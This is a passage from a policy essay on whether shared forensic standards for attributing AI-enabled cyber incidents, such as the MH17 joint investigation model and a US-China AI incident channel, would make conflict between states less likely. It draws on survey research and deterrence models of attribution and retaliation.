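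In February 2023 the team reported strong indications that President Putin had personally approved the supply of the missile system, but said it could not prove this well enough to prosecute anyone. The team had taken about two years to identify the weapon and nearly four to identify the brigade. After more than eight years, it still had not established who gave the order.

The team also found a way to use secret evidence. The United States had information about the missile's path, but releasing it would have revealed American intelligence methods. Washington let Dutch military intelligence and a Dutch counter-terrorism prosecutor study the material and write a report that the investigators could use. The Dutch officials served as the trusted examiner described in the worked example. The arrangement worked because they came from a friendly state and the investigators also had plenty of public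 evidence, including intercepted phone calls, photographs and videos.

Russia denied responsibility for shooting down Flight MH17. In 2018 its defence ministry claimed that the missile had belonged to Ukraine and that videos of the launcher were fakes, and in 2020 Russia withdrew from talks with the Netherlands and Australia. In 2025 the council of the UN's aviation agency and the European Court of Human Rights both found against it. Russia still rejects the findings, but other governments and courts no longer depend on one country's word.

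For AI-enabled incidents, this is probably the easiest model to copy, because affected states can form a joint team without anyone else's permission. Its weakness is that victims are among the investigators. Russia objected that Ukraine was a member while Russia was not, and a joint team investigating a Chinese or American agent would face the same complaint.

### Shared laboratory exercises

The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group makes no accusations. Scientists and police officers founded it in the mid-1990s, when smugglers were moving nuclear material out of the former Soviet Union. It sends samples of the same material to laboratories in different countries, which analyse them as if police had just seized them. The laboratories report their findings after 24 hours, one week and two months, and then compare results.

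These exercises show which measurements laboratories can make reliably and how much anyone can know after a day, which is close to what the minister in the border dispute needed. They have not identified any smugglers, so no accused state has had to react to them.

A version for AI would be cheap. An organiser could stage incidents with real agents, some as attacks and some as accidents, and send the same disk images and provider logs to teams in several countries. Because the organiser knows the answers, it can check how often each team is right when it reports a given level of confidence. Suppose two teams each report "high confidence" in ten cases, and one is right nine times and the other six. A government should treat a warning from the less accurate team more cautiously. Ten cases are too few to be sure of the difference, though, because two teams that each have a 75% chance of being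 right in any case would differ by at least this much about one time in five. The organiser would need many more staged incidents before ranking the teams.

Staged cases also have limits. The teams know the evidence is fabricated, and a real intelligence service would put more effort into a false flag than an exercise organiser would. Governments might also hold back their best analysts to avoid revealing their skills.

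### The Paris network and the UN mechanism

The Paris Peace Forum launched the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) in July 2026 and leads the network's work on AI misuse with the General Purpose AI Policy Lab. INTAiC brings together AI laboratories, security firms, researchers, civil society groups and public agencies. Its main planned product is an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index, with the first edition planned for the Forum's meeting in November 2026. The network also plans to brief UN bodies, the G7 and the G20, and to train governments with less expertise.

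The network has a similar membership to RAND's consortium but a much smaller task. It will publish a periodic summary of what its partners have already published or choose to contribute, and each partner keeps control of its own data. The founders think combining the partners' views is more useful for showing how the threat is changing than for establishing whether AI played a part in any one case. The index will not identify whose agent was in a victim's network.

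The paper's most relevant contribution to a forensic standard may be its vocabulary. It distinguishes between assistive use, in which a person directs every step; agentic use, in which the system chains tasks with partial autonomy; and fully autonomous operation. If every incident report used these categories, readers would not have to guess what a phrase like "AI-powered attack" means. In the same paper, INTERPOL, the international police organisation, also asks for common terms, structured reports and trusted channels that still protect sensitive techniques.

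The UN's Global Mechanism on the security of information technology began work in 2026. It permanently replaces a series of temporary UN groups, the last of which finished in July 2025. All member states can take part. They meet in an annual plenary session and in two thematic groups, one of them on helping countries build their capacity. A conference will review the mechanism every five years.

Because the mechanism decides by consensus, it is unlikely to acquire the power to assign blame. But it inherits a directory of official contacts, which more than a hundred states had joined under the previous group, so a government that finds a suspicious agent in its networks can look up whom to call in another country. The directory would be a natural place for a standard form for AI-enabled incidents, if no state objected.

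### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China are the only two governments to have announced a channel between them specifically for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Both governments announced the channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week.

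*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council announced "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders agreed on that term, but the Chinese statement does not use it.

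The difference is harmless if both terms mean the same thing. But if American officials came to read "super intelligence" as covering only the most advanced systems, damage to a power station by a small model would count as an incident in Beijing but might not in Washington.

The two governments also described the accompanying dialogue in almost the same words, as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the first round took place during economic and trade talks in the United States. Trade officials may talk to each other most, but they do not run cyber defence or have access to intercepted messages.

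ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, on a separate military track, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Either channel could handle a case where an AI system accidentally got into a military network, and neither government has said which one would.

On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as under development. Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it, which incidents would have to be reported or what should happen after an alert. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that when the two leaders met again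 in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. That agreement concerns how the two armed forces use AI, not how they would report an accident. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a discussion on 23 November of how the two countries were "moving forward" with the channel.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, and one government may have only minutes to decide whether the other attacked it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says in the article that a communication channel between the two countries does not require them to trust each other first, only to accept that they share certain weaknesses. Sun wants named contact points, agreed classes of incident and emergency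 procedures, which could help establish facts and intentions early on.

Earlier phone lines between the United States and China did not always work. Lim and Kok write that in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A phone line is useful only if somebody has permission to answer it, and a government that suspects an attack may prefer to stay silent until it has decided what to do.

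Bessent's description of the channel creates another problem, because each government is supposed to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving "its" models. The leading Chinese models are open-weight, so criminals in a third country could use one on their own machines to attack an American hospital, and no one in China would know. If the duty depended on the operator's location instead, the Chinese government would have to report incidents caused by operators in China, which it had some chance of discovering, whichever country's model they used.

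Companies would usually know about an incident first, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach, but the public details of the channel include no deadline for an American or Chinese company to inform its own government, which could then warn the other government. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement is a key missing element.

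The two governments could fill many of these gaps without anything as ambitious as a common investigator. A first message could give the time of the incident, the network addresses involved, whether the agent is still running, and what the sender does not yet know. The sender would also promise to preserve the logs and the exact model version. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation might begin with limited, nonsensitive technical information. Most of that message would qualify, but a government would hesitate to send the network addresses if the same machines also carried its own intelligence operations.

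## Whether shared forensic standards make conflict less likely

Many supporters of a shared forensic standard hope that it would make conflict between states less likely, as well as improving investigations. That hope depends on four claims:

1. Doubt about who carried out an attack leads states to respond dangerously.
2. Shared standards reduce mistakes and disagreements about who did it.
3. States would follow the standards and accept findings against themselves.
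4. Governments that can identify their attackers show more restraint.

### Does doubt lead to dangerous responses?

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the Defense Department found intruders in its networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators first blamed Iraq. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that Washington even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

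The Solar Sunrise case is a good example of what supporters of a standard want to prevent. But the danger arose because officials took seriously the mistaken idea that Iraq was responsible. If they had doubted Iraq's role more, they would have had less reason to send anyone.

Surveys also suggest that doubt about who carried out an attack usually makes people less willing to retaliate. Shandler's team asked 2,025 people to choose between pairs of scenarios. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70 per cent certain that China had attacked the United States in one scenario, and 40 per cent certain that Britain had in the other. Support for retaliation fell with the stated certainty, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). The research article, *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, adds that people gave allies the benefit of the doubt more readily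 than rivals. Doubt therefore restrains people least when the suspect is a rival, which is when a mistake would be most dangerous.

Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to uncertainty* (2023) found that the certainty and timing of an attribution affected support for retaliation more than the amount of damage did. By contrast, in an experiment by Leal and Musgrave, described in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), Americans chose harsher retaliation as the harm grew, especially when people died. The SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which attackers used a software update to get into US government networks, provoked less anger than hypothetical attacks often do. Most of the calls for retaliation came from politicians, and The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that the public was sceptical of retaliating.

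*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reports a survey of 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, chosen because members of the public don't order retaliation. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. The attack was either armed or digital, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. Cadets were more likely to escalate after the more deniable attacks, but they chose less intense retaliation.

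Part of the first result comes from how Sukin and Hedgecock defined escalation. They counted a response as an escalation if it answered a cyberattack with an armed attack, or a proxy's attack with an attack on the proxy's sponsor. Under this definition, cadets could not escalate after an armed attack by the Iranian army, but could escalate in two ways after a cyberattack by insurgents. The finding about intensity is less affected because it compares the responses themselves.

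Cyber operations have seldom escalated. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20 of them. Baliga and colleagues think that Israel was the first state to answer a cyber threat directly with military force, when in 2019 it bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) lists several cases of American restraint, including the response to the theft of 21.5 million people's personal records from the US government.

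This record has limits, because governments may have retaliated in secret and most of the attacks did too little damage to justify a war. Most also happened before AI agents could run an intrusion in minutes.

### Deniability as a way out

Some governments avoid retaliating because nobody has forced them to admit what happened. In 2007 Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Edwards and colleagues point out that Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Israel did not acknowledge it for more than a decade. Syria probably knew who had bombed it, but it had no good way to respond, and accusing Israel without responding would have made it look weak.

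Sukin and Hedgecock call this kind of political cover "deniability", and it can survive even when everybody knows who was responsible. They cite Abramson and Baram's research on the Gulf states, which found that governments used face-saving responses after cyberattacks even when they were confident who the attacker was.

If a standard required investigators to publish every finding, a leader who had planned to complain privately might feel obliged to retaliate. Letting the victim decide whether to publish would avoid this problem, but it would also let governments hide findings they disliked.

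Baliga and colleagues suggest, without modelling it, that a wrong attribution could occasionally stop a conflict from spreading. Suppose B attacks state A, which wrongly blames C and attacks it. If C can't work out who attacked it, the chain of attacks may end there. With perfect forensics, C would know A was responsible and might retaliate. Relying on such mistakes would be a bad policy, since C suffers an undeserved attack, but the example shows that better attribution can also enable retaliation that spreads a conflict.

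### Would a standard reduce error and disagreement?

The best reason to think shared forensic standards make conflict less likely is that investigators have made mistakes that simple rules would have caught, such as giving too much weight to clues that come from the same source, or overlooking the possibility of an accident.

However, forgers can also use a published rule to decide what to fake. Anyone who wants to frame a group can see from TrendAI's fixed scores, for example, that its custom malware is more useful to steal than its network addresses. The problem is worse for evidence about motive. *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from the American think tank CSIS, proposes twelve questions for governments that want to identify a state attacker, including whose interests the attack served and which state had done similar things before. An attacker who imitates a state with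 an obvious motive and a long record does not have to forge any evidence for those two questions.

Shared methods can also lead investigators to make the same mistakes. Suppose three governments investigate separately, and a forgery fools each of them one time in ten. If their errors are independent, it fools all three one time in 1,000. If they all use the same checklist and the forger has designed the evidence to pass it, they may all be wrong one time in ten, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

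A standard also cannot remove the delay in attribution. Careful work takes weeks, while the fastest intrusions take little more than an hour. In October 2025, officials, companies and academics in Singapore worked through a simulated series of AI-enabled incidents that began with one company and spread to essential services. According to *Responding to AI-Enabled Cybercrime* (Huang, 2026), participants worried about false flags and treated naming the attacker as a policy choice. They were reluctant to escalate on early signs, but thought AI could make an incident spread faster, leaving them less time to become confident.

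Huang recommends intermediate steps, such as sharing information early without a public announcement. A standard could support these steps by defining what an investigator may say on the first day. This would reduce error mainly by limiting what investigators claim early on.

Even if shared forensic standards led analysts to agree on who was responsible for an incident, a government might still fail to convince much of its public. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* used survey experiments to examine how Americans judge claims about who carried out a cyberattack, and found political polarisation, particularly over the threat from Russia.

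### Would states accept findings against themselves?

Past cases offer little evidence that shared forensic standards make conflict less likely, since accused states have often rejected the findings against them. Syria and Russia rejected findings that Syria had used chemical weapons, and Russia still denies shooting down flight MH17. When the United States accused China of the Volt Typhoon hacking, China accused the United States in return. North Korea denied hacking Sony and offered a joint investigation, which the United States refused.

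Western governments don't always accept adverse findings either. The United States withdrew from the *Nicaragua* case before the International Court of Justice ruled against it in 1986, and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

CSIS interviewed officials in a range of countries and concluded that no country would let a third party decide who had attacked it. Organisations that had considered becoming neutral investigators were reluctant to tell CSIS that they would name China or the United States if the evidence led there, although they were willing to name weaker states such as North Korea. An investigator who named only weak states would be of little use in the conflicts that matter most.

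CSIS thinks the International Atomic Energy Agency is the wrong model. Its inspectors rely on a treaty that nearly all states have joined, can report violations to the Security Council, and measure physical traces of nuclear material. Nuclear powers also want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, while states with strong hacking units have no comparable wish to stop hacking.

States can use agreed rules to block an accusation. According to CSIS, Russia proposed the 2015 UN norm on considering all relevant information so that it could later object to attributions. A longer standard would give an accused government more grounds to object, because it could point to any step the accuser had skipped.

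Supporters reasonably reply that a standard could work without the accused state's consent if enough other states used it to decide whether to support the victim. CSIS expects the accused to deny everything, and thinks the purpose of evidence is to persuade other governments and the public. Its example is the Western effort in the 1990s to get China to stop selling missiles. Officials raised the subject at every meeting for several years and shared intelligence such as satellite photographs.

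Some accused states eventually admit responsibility, though governments find it much easier to admit an accident than an attack. Libya accepted responsibility in 2003 for its officials' part in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, but only after years of UN sanctions. When a Ukrainian airliner crashed near Tehran in January 2020, Iran's government first called reports of a missile false. Three days later it admitted that its forces had shot the plane down, which it could present as a terrible mistake.

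### The 75 per cent threshold

Better attribution helps a government avoid punishing the wrong state, but it also helps the government punish the state responsible, which may start a longer conflict.

Suppose that the victim values punishing the guilty state at 1 and punishing an innocent one at −3. If its confidence that its suspect is guilty is *p*, the expected value of retaliation is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 75 per cent. At 60 per cent confidence, the expected value is −0.6, so the victim holds back. If a forensic standard raises its confidence to 80 per cent, the expected value becomes +0.2 and the victim retaliates.

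A good standard won't always raise confidence in a suspect's guilt, since some suspects are innocent. The table shows 30 cases that start at 60 per cent confidence and 30 that start at 80 per cent. In the first group, the standard raises confidence to 80 per cent in 20 cases and lowers it to 20 per cent in the other 10. In the second, it raises confidence to 95 per cent in 20 cases and lowers it to 50 per cent in the other 10.

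| | Cases starting at 60% | Cases starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliations without the standard | 0 | 30, of which 6 hit the wrong state |
| Retaliations with the standard | 20, of which 4 hit the wrong state | 20, of which 1 hits the wrong state |

The standard prevents ten retaliations and five of the six mistakes if governments would otherwise have acted too soon. If they would otherwise have waited, it causes 20 retaliations, including four against innocent states. Solar Sunrise is an example of the first situation, but the surveys and the history of restraint suggest that governments would have waited in many ordinary cases.

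This calculation leaves out attacks that never happen because the attacker expects to be identified by the victim. Including them requires modeling the attackers as well.

### Deterrence with several suspects

Baliga and colleagues model one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it knows how much the attack would be worth to it. The defender then sees evidence, which may point to the wrong attacker, raise a false alarm, or miss a real attack. The defender decides whom to punish, if anyone.

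They set the harm that punishment does to an attacker at 1. The defender gains *y* by punishing the guilty party and loses 1 − *y* by punishing an innocent one. The defender therefore punishes a suspect when it puts the probability of guilt above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 1/4, the gain is 1/4 and the loss 3/4, which gives the same 75 per cent threshold as before.

An attacker strikes if the attack is worth more than the extra risk of punishment it brings. For an attack worth *x*, the condition is

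*x* > the sum, over every kind of evidence *s*, of [π₁(*s*) − π₀(*s*)] × *r*(*s*)

Here π₁(*s*) is the chance that the defender sees evidence *s* if this attacker strikes, π₀(*s*) is the chance that it sees the same evidence when nobody strikes, and *r*(*s*) is the chance that it then punishes this attacker. If the defender would have blamed the attacker anyway, the attacker has less reason to hold back.

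When one state attacks more, suspicion of the others falls. Suppose two states attack equally often and some evidence fits both equally well. Each is then 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If one starts attacking twice as often, the probability that it is guilty rises to 67 per cent and the other's falls to 33. The other state now runs less risk of punishment, so it attacks more too. Baliga and colleagues prove that this process settles at a single level of attacks. The states can't all reduce suspicion of themselves by attacking more, because if every state doubled its attacks, each would remain at least as suspect as before.

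Russia's use of North Korean internet addresses during the 2018 Olympics fits this pattern, since North Korea was already a suspect after the Sony hack. China's reputation similarly helps other attackers hide. American investigators traced the Titan Rain intrusions of the early 2000s to China, but Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that rogue Chinese civilians, or another country disguising its tracks, might have been responsible.

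In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate the others. It prefers to imitate states that attack often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. A standard that made one state's methods easier to recognise would therefore make that state more attractive to imitate.

### Which improvements help

Four kinds of improvement always reduce attacks in the model:

- The defender detects attacks it used to miss, and always identifies the culprits correctly.
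- The defender stops detecting attacks that it can't attribute firmly enough to punish. This sounds odd, but such cases make the evidence against everyone else less clear.
- It has fewer false alarms.
- It detects more attacks of every kind, while its ability to identify the attackers stays the same.

Two other kinds of improvement can make matters worse. One is detecting more of the attacks that are especially hard to attribute. In an invented example, Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and punishes a suspect when it is more than 75 per cent confident of guilt. At first Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects always look Israeli, while the Saudi ones look Israeli half the time. Israel uses 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50 per cent. When the evidence looks Israeli, Iran is therefore 76 per cent sure that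 Israel is guilty, so it retaliates.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, which look Saudi. If nobody changed their behaviour, Iran would now be only 38 per cent confident that an attack that looked Saudi came from Saudi Arabia, so it would stop punishing the Saudis. Saudi Arabia would then attack at every opportunity, including with attacks that look Israeli. Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt would fall to 62 per cent, and it would stop punishing Israel too. In the end, both countries attack whenever they can and Iran never retaliates, although it now detects more attacks.

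The other risky improvement is looking for near-certain proof when the existing evidence already leads to retaliation. Suppose the United States retaliates at least half the time when an attack comes from North Korean servers. It then discovers code that only North Koreans use, but that appears in just a quarter of their attacks. When the code is missing, American officials now suspect a false alarm and hesitate to retaliate. In this example, North Korea attacks at 33 per cent of its opportunities, up from 25 per cent.

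The same could happen with AI agents. If a standard treated a match in a provider's logs as the normal proof, a state could run an open-weight model on its own machines and then cite the lack of a match as evidence of its innocence.

The defender can do better by deciding in advance how it will respond. In another example, the attacker strikes at every opportunity if the defender decides case by case, but at only one in four if the defender commits to a rule of punishing often after the strongest evidence and never after middling evidence. A forensic standard with agreed levels of confidence would make such a rule easier to state, though a leader would find it hard to keep after a devastating attack with only middling evidence. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, warn against concentrating on China and Russia and hitting back hard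 every time, because this tempts other countries to attack and risks punishing the wrong one.

### Fewer attacks, more retaliation

The model ends when the defender retaliates, so it can't show whether the punished state then strikes back. To see why this matters, suppose a state could carry out 100 operations a year, with their value to it spread evenly between zero and the harm it would suffer if punished. It carries out those worth more to it than the expected harm from punishment.

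| Chance that the victim identifies the state firmly enough to retaliate | Attacks | Retaliations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 |

Raising the chance of attributing an attack from 20 to 50 per cent prevents 30 attacks but leads to nine more retaliations. Retaliations fall back to their original number only when the chance reaches 80 per cent. Any improvement is therefore worthwhile if most of the danger comes from the attacks, but a moderately good standard could be worse than none if most of it comes from retaliation that escalates.

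The benefit also depends on attackers knowing that the victim has improved. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can signal its ability to retaliate but can't prove it. In some outcomes, the signal deters the attacker. A public standard, with published results from staged exercises, might be a more convincing signal than a minister's speech.

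### The blame game

Edwards and colleagues start instead from the problem that some attackers don't care whether the victim blames them. In their model, player A decides whether to attack and player B decides whether to blame A. A is vulnerable if blame would hurt it, and B may or may not know whether A is vulnerable.

B gains *g* by blaming a vulnerable attacker. Blaming one that it can't hurt costs *C*, because B looks powerless or suffers a further attack. Saying nothing costs *n*, mainly because of public anger. If B doesn't know whether A is vulnerable, it should blame A when it thinks the probability is higher than

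(*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*)

For example, if *C* is 6, *g* is 2 and *n* is 2, B needs to be more than 50 per cent confident. If public anger raises *n* to 5, the threshold falls to 12.5 per cent. Public anger can therefore make it rational for a leader to accuse somebody on poor evidence. A shared standard might help by giving the leader a respectable reason to wait, which would make silence less damaging.

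In Edwards and colleagues' model, an attacker that isn't vulnerable to blame always attacks, whatever the victim knows. They conclude that a victim rarely deters anyone just by getting better at attribution. It has to reduce what the attacker gains or make blame more damaging to the attacker. They thought that Russia was not vulnerable in 2016, and that the US government blamed it anyway because of growing public pressure.

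This is more pessimistic than the conclusion of Baliga and colleagues, who assume that punishment always hurts. The two models agree more closely about vulnerable attackers. Suppose a vulnerable state would gain 3 from an attack and being blamed would set it back by 10. Facing an unsure victim, it will hold back if it believes there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the victim knows enough to hurt it. A well-known standard could raise its estimate of that chance.

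Edwards and colleagues also argue that if only one of two rivals is good at attribution, the other may expect to be a victim and attack first, because it has little to lose. They conclude that the rivalry would be more stable if both improved. This supports sharing forensic methods to help states that are weaker at attribution investigate, but a government with a lead may not want to give it up.

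### Accidents and third-party false flags

The case for a shared standard is strongest when neither government wanted the incident. In Solar Sunrise, both Washington and Baghdad would have benefited from learning quickly that the intruders were teenagers. The same is true when an AI agent accesses a foreign ministry's files by mistake, or when a third state plants evidence to set two others against each other. The accused government has reason to open its records, and the victim has reason to examine them. Edwards and colleagues show that an accident or a third party can end peace between two rivals if the victim wrongly blames its rival and the rival strikes back.

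Washington and Beijing still need a way to talk. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments should start talking regularly before they need to.

Sceptics can answer that a guilty government would also claim an accident, and that an official procedure for accidents would give it a ready-made excuse. A government framed by a third party may be unable to clear itself without showing foreigners its own networks, which it will refuse to do if it has real operations to hide.

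This objection is weaker if a government that claims an incident was an accident must open its records for comparison with those held elsewhere. An intelligence service could still prepare a cover story, but it would have to plant the supporting records before the attack. Refusing to provide records would then be weak evidence of a deliberate attack, since innocent governments also keep secrets.

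### Deliberate operations by states

A shared forensic standard helps least when a state has ordered the attack. Its government already knows the truth and will deny it. The victim may also know, from intercepted messages that it won't share under any common procedure. Publishing a finding could then do harm by ending the silence that let both sides de-escalate.

Supporters can reply that most countries have no such intelligence. When the United States and China accuse each other, a government in Africa or South America has to decide whom to believe, and it often believes the one it depends on more. A common standard would let that government ask both accusers the same questions and see which one answered them. The government's support could make sanctions more effective, and the prospect of losing it might deter some attacks.

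That reply depends on someone applying the standard to the most powerful states, and the organisations CSIS questioned were unwilling to do so. A group of smaller governments could still publish its own assessments, but it would have to accept that China or the United States might punish it through trade or by cutting off the threat warnings its defences rely on.
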